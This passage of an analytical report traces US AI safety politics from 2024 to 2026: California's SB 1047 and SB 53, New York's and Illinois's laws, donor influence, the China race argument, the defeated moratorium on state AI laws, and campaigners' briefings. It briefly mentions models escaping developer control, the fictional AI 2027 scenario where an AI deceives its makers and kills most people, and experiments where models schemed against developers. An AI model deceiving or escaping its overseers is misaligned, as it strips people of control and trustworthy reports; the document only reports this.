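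Wiener replied in a statement on the California State Senate website that Newsom had faulted the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". He added that he would have welcomed these comments while there was still time to amend it. The two complaints can be reconciled, since a governor could want rules that depend on how people use a model, whatever its size. But such rules work badly for the risk at issue, because a model might escape its developer's control during training or testing, before a rule about its use in hospitals or banks would apply. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, argued on his blog thezvi that this approach would let companies develop systems unsafely and would then restrict what people may ask of them, with no way to enforce the restriction on users or the systems.

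SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, casts doubt on how much the threshold mattered to him. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 calculations and adds a revenue test, so its main duties fall on fewer companies than SB 1047's would have. It has no shutdown requirement, ban on releasing dangerous models, or penalties tied to the cost of training. Newsom may have changed his mind about thresholds, but it seems more likely that his main objection to SB 1047 was the severity of its duties.

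### Whether money bought the alarm

The suspicion of self-interest falls on donors and on companies. Politico made the best-known case against the donors in October 2023, and Lazzaro (2023) summarised it for Fortune in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The three senators closest to Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had one of these fellows, as did Richard Blumenthal, whose fellow had come straight from OpenAI. Critics feared that the network would draw Washington's attention to long-term risks and away from rules that would restrain companies now.

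A separate non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, ran the fellowships. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts set the agenda, and refuses money from donors who want particular policies. Most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, well below what AI companies pay. Zwetsloot acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had incubated the programme and provided almost $3 million for its first class. Open Philanthropy did have ties to the industry, having committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

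Horizon spent $2.66 million in its first year as an independent organisation, far less than the nearly $69 million that five big technology companies spent on federal lobbying in 2022. The comparison slightly understates Horizon's influence, because its fellows already work in government offices and may help to draft bills, while lobbyists have to ask for meetings. The law has allowed non-profits to pay for such placements since 1970, but Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement a conflict of interest in the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

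The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. It noted that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who hosted a fellow, later introduced a bill to give American buyers priority over foreign ones for advanced chips. Banks's office did not reply when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had shaped the bill. Many members of the effective altruism movement, who try to find the most effective ways to do good and often worry about AI, favour limits on chip exports to China, as do plenty of defence hawks. Some fellows have published essays against the apocalyptic arguments about AI.

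Jason Matheny, chief executive of the RAND Corporation, a large research organisation, has close ties to effective altruism and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. The Examiner reports that he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a White House action expected the following week. Biden signed his AI order on 30 October. Matheny's remark is stronger evidence of influence than any list of placements because someone inside the network was claiming credit for a specific measure, though think-tank chiefs tend to exaggerate their influence when they talk to their own staff.

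The same network had access in Congress but achieved little there. The 2024 roadmap by Schumer, Heinrich, Rounds and Young left any rules to committees. If the fellows were there to get strict laws on catastrophic risk, they failed. Congress had failed to regulate technology companies for years before any fellow arrived, so the diversion theory isn't needed to explain the lack of rules, though a critic could note that the theory predicts it.

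The accusation has since grown larger and more partisan. Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* quotes a New York Post article about a report by the Bull Moose Project. The report describes a network of donors around Moskovitz's organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, that has spent $5.9 billion and pledged $37.8 billion more. These totals are a poor measure of spending on AI warnings, because Coefficient also gives heavily to causes such as global health. The article quotes Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, an industry-backed group, who says the "doomers" don't care that America might fall behind in the AI race.

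The evidence supports a limited version of the charge. Donors who believed in the danger paid to place informed people close to policymakers, and this probably made officials take the danger more seriously. There is little sign that the donors were pretending. Donor money also does not explain why Hinton left his job at Google.

### Whether companies wanted the rules

Critics accuse AI companies of exaggerating the danger so that governments will impose rules that only large firms can afford. Sam Altman's 2023 proposal for a licensing agency fits this accusation well. Economists have long known that an established firm may welcome a costly rule if it costs competitors more. Talk of extinction might also work as advertising, since it suggests to buyers that the product is very powerful. People made similar accusations against Jacob Coxon when he left Anthropic in September 2026.

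SB 1047 was a good test of the accusation that large AI companies use alarm to win rules that protect them from start-ups, and it provided evidence against it. The bill addressed catastrophic risk, imposed high costs and exempted small developers, which is roughly what a company seeking such protection should want. OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought it. Defenders of the theory can say that these companies wanted a different rule, perhaps a federal one they could help write. That may be true of OpenAI, but it makes the theory harder to test, because it can then explain support and opposition equally well.

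The companies' later behaviour supports a milder accusation. In April 2026, OpenAI backed an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have limited developers' liability for catastrophes (Fortune, 2026). Experts told Fortune that the bill set a very low bar and was unlikely to pass. Anthropic supported a rival bill that called for public safety plans, incident reports and liability for serious harm to children. Weeks later, both companies endorsed SB 315, which mainly requires disclosure and audits. *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* (Schweikert, 2026) reported that industry lobbyists had urged Illinois legislators to follow California and New York and help create a "de facto" national standard.

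So the large developers seem to like rules that match what they already do, apply everywhere and carry modest penalties. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though some reported less than others. A law of this kind costs the careful companies little and their less careful competitors somewhat more. This gives Anthropic a real commercial advantage, but it hardly protects any company from competition by start-ups, which the main duties don't cover.

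### The laws that passed

After his veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to advise the state on frontier AI. One of them was Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047. Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025 and expanded it that summer, after the experts had reported. The law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), mention their report by name. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists Anthropic among the bill's supporters, and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among its opponents. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

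SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model and regularly send the state a summary of any risks they find in using their models internally. This last duty matters for existential risk because a company may use its most capable system for months before releasing it. SB 53 also covers loss of control more explicitly than SB 1047 did. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" if this could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage.

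New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, sponsored it in the Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that legislators amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, brought it close to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that they cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million instead of $10 million, and a later one $3 million instead of $30 million. The original maximums match what SB 1047's percentages would have produced for a $100 million training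 run.

New York kept some provisions that are stricter than California's. The New York State Senate (2026) text gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and creates an office within the state's financial regulator that can write further rules. Large developers must register with the office and fund its work.

Illinois moved fastest. Legislators announced SB 315 on 13 May 2026, the state Senate passed it by 52 votes to 5, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July. It brings back the annual outside audit from SB 1047. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors cannot have a financial stake in the developer and must have access to unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking or require them to read the documents on its premises. The NYU Stern Center for Business and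 Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) points out that the auditors check whether a company follows its own standards but don't have to decide whether those standards are good.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 calculations and $100 million in computing; costly fine-tuned versions | Over 10^26 calculations | Over 10^26 calculations | Over 10^26 calculations |
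| Who has the main duties | Every developer of a covered model | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Safety plan | Before training; published with redactions | Published framework | Published framework, "in detail" | Published framework from 2028 |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
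| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Outside audit | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%; damages | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Civil penalties, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |
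| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Staff who handle safety risks | None in the act | Staff who handle safety risks |
| In force | Never | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |

As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because Congress is unlikely to pass an AI law soon. Federal politicians have tried to override state AI laws, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

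### Whether the defeated bill prepared the way

The connection is unusually easy to trace in California, where the same senator wrote both bills. SB 53 kept SB 1047's computing threshold, requirement to publish safety plans, whistleblower protections and proposed public computing cluster. The veto led to the expert report, which gave Newsom a basis for signing SB 53. Political scientists who follow Kingdon would recognise this sequence, in which a failed proposal leaves behind a worked-out policy and people who know how to defend it. New York's original thresholds and penalties resemble SB 1047's too closely to be a coincidence, and Illinois legislators openly copied both states.

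Some of this would probably have happened without SB 1047. The large developers had published their own safety frameworks, Europe had already legislated, and models kept improving. A legislator starting from nothing in 2025 could have required companies to publish what they were already writing. SB 1047 probably made this easier by showing companies what a harsher law looked like. Anthropic's move from lukewarm approval of SB 1047 to support for SB 53 fits that explanation, but Anthropic might have supported SB 53 anyway because it required less.

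The three laws that followed SB 1047 kept its documentation requirements but dropped most of its power to stop developers. Under all three, a developer may weaken its safety framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. If a model escapes its developer's control but injures nobody, the developer generally has to report the escape only if the model deceived the developer in a way that materially raised catastrophic risk. SB 1047 would have required developers to report any escape of a model's weights that raised the risk of critical harm. It would also have let California go to court to stop a release that posed an unreasonable risk, a power that none of the three laws gives a state.

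## The race with China and the attempt to stop state AI laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to stop every state from enforcing its own AI laws for ten years. Supporters of the ban answered calls for caution by arguing that China would take the lead if the United States restricted its own companies, which didn't require them to deny that AI is dangerous. This framing of AI as a race became official policy that year. The ban still failed, largely because Republicans who also wanted to beat China opposed it.

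### The argument and its weak points

The argument has three premises:

1. The country that leads in AI will gain a decisive advantage.
2. Rules slow the leader down.
3. China will not slow down if the United States does.

If all three are true, a cautious country weakens itself without making the world safer. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) says politicians therefore conclude that they should keep rules on domestic developers to a minimum and secure the lead before treaties can erode it. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, described a choice between outracing China in innovation and saddling developers with "European-style regulations".

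The first premise is that the United States and China are racing toward a single goal. *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) argues that the two countries aren't converging on the same path. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars in the hope of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI). China has several other goals, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and AGI. China's strength seems to lie more in getting AI into wide use.

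One reply is that AI may soon improve itself. ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* calls it reasonable to predict that automated research would quickly widen the American lead, and a gap of a few months might then become permanent. But people who warn of extinction fear this same scenario, because systems that improve so fast may escape their makers' control. Anyone who uses it to argue that the lead is decisive also has to explain why the winner would still control its AI.

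The security expert Bruce Schneier disputes the claim that rules slow the leader, telling The Wash's *GOP pushes for AI deregulation to ‘stay ahead of China’* that AI succeeds in heavily regulated places such as the European Union. Europe is a poor example, since most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. A better objection is that some rules burden companies far less than others, and California's SB 53 mostly asks large companies to publish what they were already writing. Supporters of the ban reply that the burdens add up. Sam Altman told Cruz at a hearing in May 2025 that he could hardly imagine how OpenAI would comply with 50 different sets of rules. His complaint is fair, but it is a better argument for a single national standard than for having no rules.

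The Wire China's *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are* (2025) argues that Beijing is pursuing long-term development rather than superintelligence. The evidence is hard to interpret from outside China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China isn't obviously trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, "at any rate in public", while ChinaTalk points out that the idea that machines could improve themselves to human level isn't uniquely American. Repeated American claims that China is already racing may also lead it to start.

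Even if China would never slow down alone, it might do so under an agreement that both sides could verify. The third premise is therefore a much stronger argument against a unilateral American pause than against a treaty. In practice, framing AI development as a race seems to hurt the prospects of both, since *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also blames that framing for reducing international efforts to unenforceable statements of principle.

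Many of the people who invoke the race with China benefit from doing so. A passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the race largely a fiction, spread by people who gain investment and looser rules from it. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) reports that company witnesses at the Senate's 2023 and 2024 AI hearings linked unrestrained development to American values, and that several senators then did the same. In the Transformer newsletter's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Samm Sacks of the think tank New America says that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything" and get it done.

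Self-interest doesn't disprove the argument that the US must stay ahead of China, or the warnings of extinction. People with nothing to sell also believed the US had to stay ahead. The Wire China notes that the Biden administration reportedly built its chip export controls partly to keep the lead in AGI.

### DeepSeek and the Paris speech

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump took office and revoked Biden's AI order, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that anyone could download and that reasoned almost as well as the best American ones. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day. The investor Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", a phrase journalists repeated widely. Trump described R1 as a wake-up call for American industry. The Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit*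 (2025) reported that some in Congress wanted to limit the use of DeepSeek's product over security concerns.

The coverage made the race easy to picture, but it didn't cause the turn against regulation. Trump had already revoked Biden's order, and on 23 January, four days before the market panic, he signed another to remove "barriers to American leadership" in AI. The same news could have raised the worry that powerful models can't be recalled once people have downloaded them, but officials who already thought in terms of a race took it as proof that they were in one.

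Vice President JD Vance explained the new policy on 11 February at the AI Action Summit in Paris, a successor to the Bletchley Park meeting. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his best-known line, that the future of AI won't be won "by hand-wringing about safety", and his alternative, building power plants and chip factories. Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists his four priorities: keeping American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and pursuing growth that benefits workers.

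Vance added that concerns about safety don't all "go out the window". *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) reported this caveat, but most coverage omitted it. More than 60 nations signed a joint statement at the summit, but the United States and Britain did not.

### A ten-year ban inside a tax bill

The plan to stop state AI laws came from the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, where Adam Thierer proposed a moratorium in 2024. Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, suggested it at his May 2025 hearing. House Republicans put it into the One Big Beautiful Bill, which contained most of Trump's tax and spending plans, and the House passed the bill on 22 May by one vote.

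The text, reproduced by the Center for American Progress Action, barred states and localities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It applied to existing laws as well as new ones, and Congress put no national standard in their place. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who had voted for the 940-page bill, wrote on 3 June that she hadn't known the ban was in it. She threatened to vote against the bill if it returned to the House with the ban included.

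Republicans used a tax bill because the Senate can pass budget measures by a simple majority, without the 60 votes that most contested bills need. Everything in such a bill has to concern the budget, so Senate Republicans turned the ban into a condition on federal money. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Cruz first proposed to shut states that regulated AI out of a $42 billion broadband fund, and that a later version applied only to a new $500 million fund. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, insisted that the revised wording still put the $42 billion at risk. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on what belongs in a budget bill, let a narrower version stay.

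The change created a problem for Republicans. California could perhaps have done without the money, but rural states, many of which vote Republican, needed it for internet access. Axios (2025) found Republican senators worried about the internet grants and about AI laws their own states had passed.

The ban was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025). David Sacks, the venture capitalist who was Trump's adviser on AI, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also backed it. Seventeen Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general opposed it, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, as did organisations from the conservative Heritage Foundation to the liberal Center for American Progress.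 In their letter rejecting the ban, the governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, also endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance".

### How the Blackburn–Cruz deal collapsed

Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was one of the ban's most outspoken Republican critics. Nashville's country music industry had championed the state's ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent. On Sunday 29 June, she and Cruz announced a compromise that cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on child online safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's names, voices and likenesses. She agreed to it partly because she thought it would help get her Kids Online Safety Act through Cruz's committee, according to Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?*.

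The exemptions protected a state law only if it placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. That evening two lawyers, Arnold and Bullock (2025), pointed out in *The AI Moratorium* that the ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies because it was written to deal with AI. They added that a comma before the burden clause suggested the test applied to every law on the list. The laws Blackburn wanted to save would probably have lost their protection, and companies would have challenged them in court either way. The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* defended the text as a list of examples of laws that the ban already spared. Advocacy groups sent the lawyers' analysis to Senate leaders on Monday.

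The populist right attacked the deal the same day. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* describes how Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer, called Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, at 8 a.m. and asked for the first hour of his show, War Room. They told listeners to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for big technology companies. By Davis's own count, 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. Bannon also phoned Blackburn and promised her his audience's support. Her office later disputed that he had persuaded her to drop the deal.

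Blackburn withdrew at about eight that evening and an hour later filed an amendment with Cantwell to delete the ban. Josh Hawley and Rand Paul already opposed the ban, so the Senate was split roughly 50–50 until Susan Collins, a moderate Republican, joined them. The ban's supporters waited for Trump to rescue it. Cruz said the president had called the compromise "terrific", but Davis had been urging the White House to stay out of it, and Trump said nothing in public. Shortly after four in the morning on 1 July, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

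The final count greatly overstates the opposition. On Monday morning the ban seemed to have enough votes to pass. Once it was clear the ban would lose, Republican senators had no reason to go on record for it, and their leaders needed a united party for the tax bill. The even split late on Monday night is a better measure of what senators thought.

### What moved the votes

Concern about extinction had little to do with the defeat of the proposed ban on state AI laws. Blackburn was willing to accept a five-year federal ban on state laws about AI models if children and musicians kept their protections. She changed her mind when it appeared that they wouldn't. On the Senate floor she argued that Congress had failed to legislate and that the states were "the ones that are protecting children in the virtual space". Transformer's editor thought a ban limited to laws like SB 1047 would probably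 have passed. He can't prove that, but it is consistent with Blackburn's conduct.

People could also testify about child safety from experience, which nobody can do about a future extinction. Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, was suing the maker of a chatbot that she says pushed her 14-year-old son to kill himself. She told senators that a moratorium would give companies "a license to develop and market dangerous products". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, had just helped pass a law to protect children from AI. She told Woolf, in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, that the moratorium would undo it two years before the Texas legislature could act again.

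The ban also threatened the powers of governors and attorneys general. Bannon and Davis mostly attacked the technology companies, which many conservatives accuse of censoring them. Greene came closest to the concerns of AI researchers when she wrote that nobody knows what AI will be able to do in a decade, but her argument rested on that uncertainty and on states' rights.

People who worry about catastrophic risk helped defeat the ban. Transformer credits Encode, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Arnold and Bullock's institute, LawAI, with much of the coalition-building. They were useful because they could show Blackburn that a clause failed to do what she wanted, even if she didn't share their fears. They also gained a lot from the ban's defeat, because the House text would have made SB 53 unenforceable three months before Newsom signed it. The three state laws on catastrophic risk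 survived partly because other people opposed the ban out of concern about chatbots and country singers.

### The ban returns

On 23 July the White House published an AI Action Plan, "Winning the AI Race". Its preamble, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Trump rolls out ‘Winning the AI Race’ action plan* (2025), describes "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance as a matter of national security. The plan would withhold federal AI funding from states with burdensome rules, though Construction Dive noted a promise not to interfere with "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". Despite framing AI as a race, the plan also recommended safety research into how AI systems work and how to control them.

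Republican leaders tried again in the autumn to get a ban on state AI rules through Congress. On 18 November Trump called for one, either as a separate bill or within the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said that Republicans would try the defence bill. Common Dreams (2025) reported that a House committee was holding a hearing on the dangers of chatbots the same day, and that the Democrat Lori Trahan asked how her colleagues could reconcile the hearing with the ban. Much the same alliance opposed the ban as in the summer. UnHerd (2025) listed Bannon, Hawley and the Florida governor Ron DeSantis among the opponents, along with Gavin Newsom. In early December Republican leaders gave up on putting the ban in the defence bill because they lacked the votes.

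Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December he signed an order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which he declared the country to be "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and blamed state rules for getting in the way. The order gave officials several tasks:

- The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
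- The commerce secretary had 90 days to list "onerous" state laws and to make states with such laws ineligible for some of their remaining broadband money.
- Other agencies had to consider whether to withhold grants from states that wouldn't promise to suspend their AI laws.
- The Federal Communications Commission had to consider a national reporting standard that would override state ones.
- Sacks and the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state laws.

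The White House had evidently learned from the defeat in July. The draft bill could not preempt state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. Laws on catastrophic risk had no such exemption, and the commerce secretary had to look for laws that might violate the Constitution by forcing developers to disclose information, which could include SB 53. The exemptions applied only to the proposed bill, so the order does not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law.

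The order counts as binding action on the four levels of response, but it binds federal agencies, not states. A president can't repeal a state law, so California's remained law unless a court or Congress removed it. The threat of lawsuits didn't stop other states from passing AI laws either. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act later that month, and Illinois passed its stricter law the following spring.

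In March 2026 the White House sent Congress an outline for national legislation. A week later, Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* reported that Republicans were split over children's safety, copyright and data centres, and had not agreed on how to turn the outline into law.

### The factions up to the summer of 2026

Conservatives interviewed in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’* (Mitchell, 2026) divide Trump's coalition into four groups. Technology investors and their allies, including Andreessen and Sacks, want AI to develop as fast as possible. Bannon concedes that this group is by far the strongest on paper. Populists like Bannon worry about jobs and the power of a few companies. A pro-family group puts children and human dignity first. National-security conservatives want to keep American technology out of China.

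Tim Estes, whose company makes AI products for children's safety, told Mitchell that the last three groups make up more than 80% of Trump's base. He offered no evidence for the figure, and he has a stake in it. The groups also overlap. Hawley, for example, wants to protect children and workers, and has also proposed banning trade in AI technology with China. Some religious conservatives have a more fundamental objection. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's show, told Woolf that trying to build something greater than the human mind is among the most "blasphemous endeavors" anyone could undertake.

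Hardly any of the conservatives who fought the moratorium reject the race with China. Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, which opposed the moratorium, told the Associated Press for *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) that all conservatives want to beat China but disagree about how to do it. Hawley wants to cut off China's supply of American chips. Trump, by contrast, announced three days before he signed the December order that Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. His advisers argue that such sales keep the world dependent on American technology. They may be right, but the sales are hard to reconcile with the claim that a state law requiring safety reports would do too much harm to the country's position in the race.

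In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed an open letter asking Trump to have powerful models tested and approved before release (Fortune, 2026). Their proposal went further than any of the state laws. The same week, technology billionaires persuaded Trump not to sign an order on AI that many in Washington had thought was settled.

Democrats are also divided. The safety wing includes Scott Wiener and Alex Bores, who wrote the California and New York laws, and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who works on AI with Hawley. The labour wing worries about jobs and corporate power. Bernie Sanders, who also takes the extinction warnings seriously, and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to building AI data centres. Mark Warner of Virginia, who is closer to the growth wing, called that proposal "idiocy". John Fetterman, who is also closer to the growth wing, wrote a bill with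 the Republican Ted Budd to create automated AI laboratories. House Democrats set up a commission to work out a party position.

Party helps predict how politicians vote on AI. Senate Democrats were united against the moratorium, and most Republicans would probably have voted for it if Trump had asked them to. Party is a much poorer guide to what a politician thinks of AI, because both parties are divided over technology companies, states' rights and China. The office a politician holds also matters. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but defended California's right to pass such a law, and Republican governors opposed a ban on state AI laws that their party's leaders in Congress wanted.

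A politician who votes against preemption does not necessarily want strict limits on AI. Blackburn, who defeated the moratorium, has since proposed her own single set of federal rules, the Trump America AI Act. She promises it will protect "children, creators, conservatives, and communities", and says Trump asked her to introduce it.

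## Books, scenarios and private briefings that reached lawmakers

The opponents of the 2025 moratorium won partly because two lawyers explained one clause to the right Senate offices. Other campaigners have tried to explain the whole argument about extinction to lawmakers, some by writing forecasts and books that a busy politician might finish, and others by asking legislators for 45 minutes to make the case in person. These efforts reach far fewer people than a viral post does, but those people include legislators who can introduce bills.

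### A forecast, a book and a statement

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a story about how superintelligence might arrive. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI a year earlier because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly. In the story, a fictional American company hands most of its research over to its own AI systems. Chinese spies steal one of its models, and employees later find signs that the newest system is deceiving them. The story has two endings. In one, the company carries on for fear of losing to China, and the AI kills almost everyone by about 2030. In the other, the company slows down and returns to models that people can oversee, and humanity survives with a very small group in charge.

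In May 2025, three months after dismissing "hand-wringing" about AI safety in a Paris speech, Vice President JD Vance told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the scenario "AI 2027". Douthat asked whether the US government could pause AI development if it had to. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans could then end up "enslaved" to Chinese AI.

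An extinction warning had reached the vice president, and he responded by arguing for the race to build AI. He may not have misread the story. Fear of China leads the fictional company to disaster, but a reader who already thinks of AI as a race can easily come away more worried about losing it. Two months later, the administration still called its action plan "Winning the AI Race".

The scenario's influence on members of Congress is harder to trace. At a House hearing on competition with China in June 2025, Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats. She asked whether a country that lost control of its AI could create an independent adversary for the whole world. She could have got the idea from *AI 2027* or from advocates who were visiting congressional offices by then.

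*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, came out in September 2025 and became a bestseller. It expands the case Yudkowsky made in TIME in 2023 and explains that nobody can reliably choose what an AI system will want, because developers grow such systems through training rather than designing them line by line. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop this work.

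The former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke and several former security officials praised the book. They risked little by doing so, whereas a sitting member of Congress who endorsed it would have to defend its title to voters. A politician who uses the book's language may not have read it. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) recommended the line that AI is "grown, not built" four months before the book appeared. Leticia García Martínez, who briefs British politicians for the campaign group ControlAI, took the line from a 2024 document.

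The Statement on Superintelligence, released by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists and the public are satisfied. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who was once America's most senior military officer. Politicians of either American party could find a respectable ally on the list. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, although all three had signed the 2023 extinction statement, which did not require them to do anything.

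### How ControlAI briefs British politicians

ControlAI wants governments to prohibit superintelligence. City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* names Skype co-founder and early Anthropic investor Jaan Tallinn among ControlAI's backers. In late 2024 the group began writing to British politicians it had never met. The most detailed outside assessment is *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a colleague from an allied organisation. They declare the conflict of interest and let ControlAI comment on their draft. They count 9 to 15 ControlAI employees, about three of whom worked on outreach to UK parliamentarians.

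García Martínez estimates that 80% to 85% of the politicians were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using a chatbot now and then. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes, and that even those were not very good. A parliamentarian assured her that a company's board would stop anything too dangerous, because "that is what boards are for". An MP typically has three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in the office has time to study AI.

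García Martínez starts by handing the politician the 2023 extinction statement and letting them read the list of signatories. If she opened by claiming that AI could kill everyone, she would have to prove it on the spot, as a stranger from a campaign group. She then explains why developers can't inspect an AI system the way they inspect ordinary software, and describes experiments in which models schemed against their developers. She points out that engineers have to show that a bridge or an aircraft is safe before the public uses it. If the politician suspects that chief executives are hyping their products, she cites Hinton and employees who were willing to give up valuable shares to speak out. She also makes a clear request and asks which colleagues might be interested.

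This approach relies heavily on authority, at least at first. It suits listeners who can't check the technical claims themselves, but their agreement adds no evidence for those claims, because the politicians who trusted the scientists of 2023 are wrong if those scientists were wrong.

### What the politicians signed

ControlAI's three-paragraph *Campaign Statement* reports that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for the risk of extinction to be treated as a global priority. It praises specialised AI and asserts that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". It then asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

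Staff and MPs had warned the group that nobody would sign a text containing the word "extinction". More than a hundred politicians did, and García Martínez rightly takes this as a lesson about giving up too early. But the text uses the word only when reporting other people's opinions, and that report is accurate whether or not the signatory shares them. The text doesn't mention a ban, and signing it commits a politician only to the views that superintelligence is a security threat and that ministers should keep a promise.

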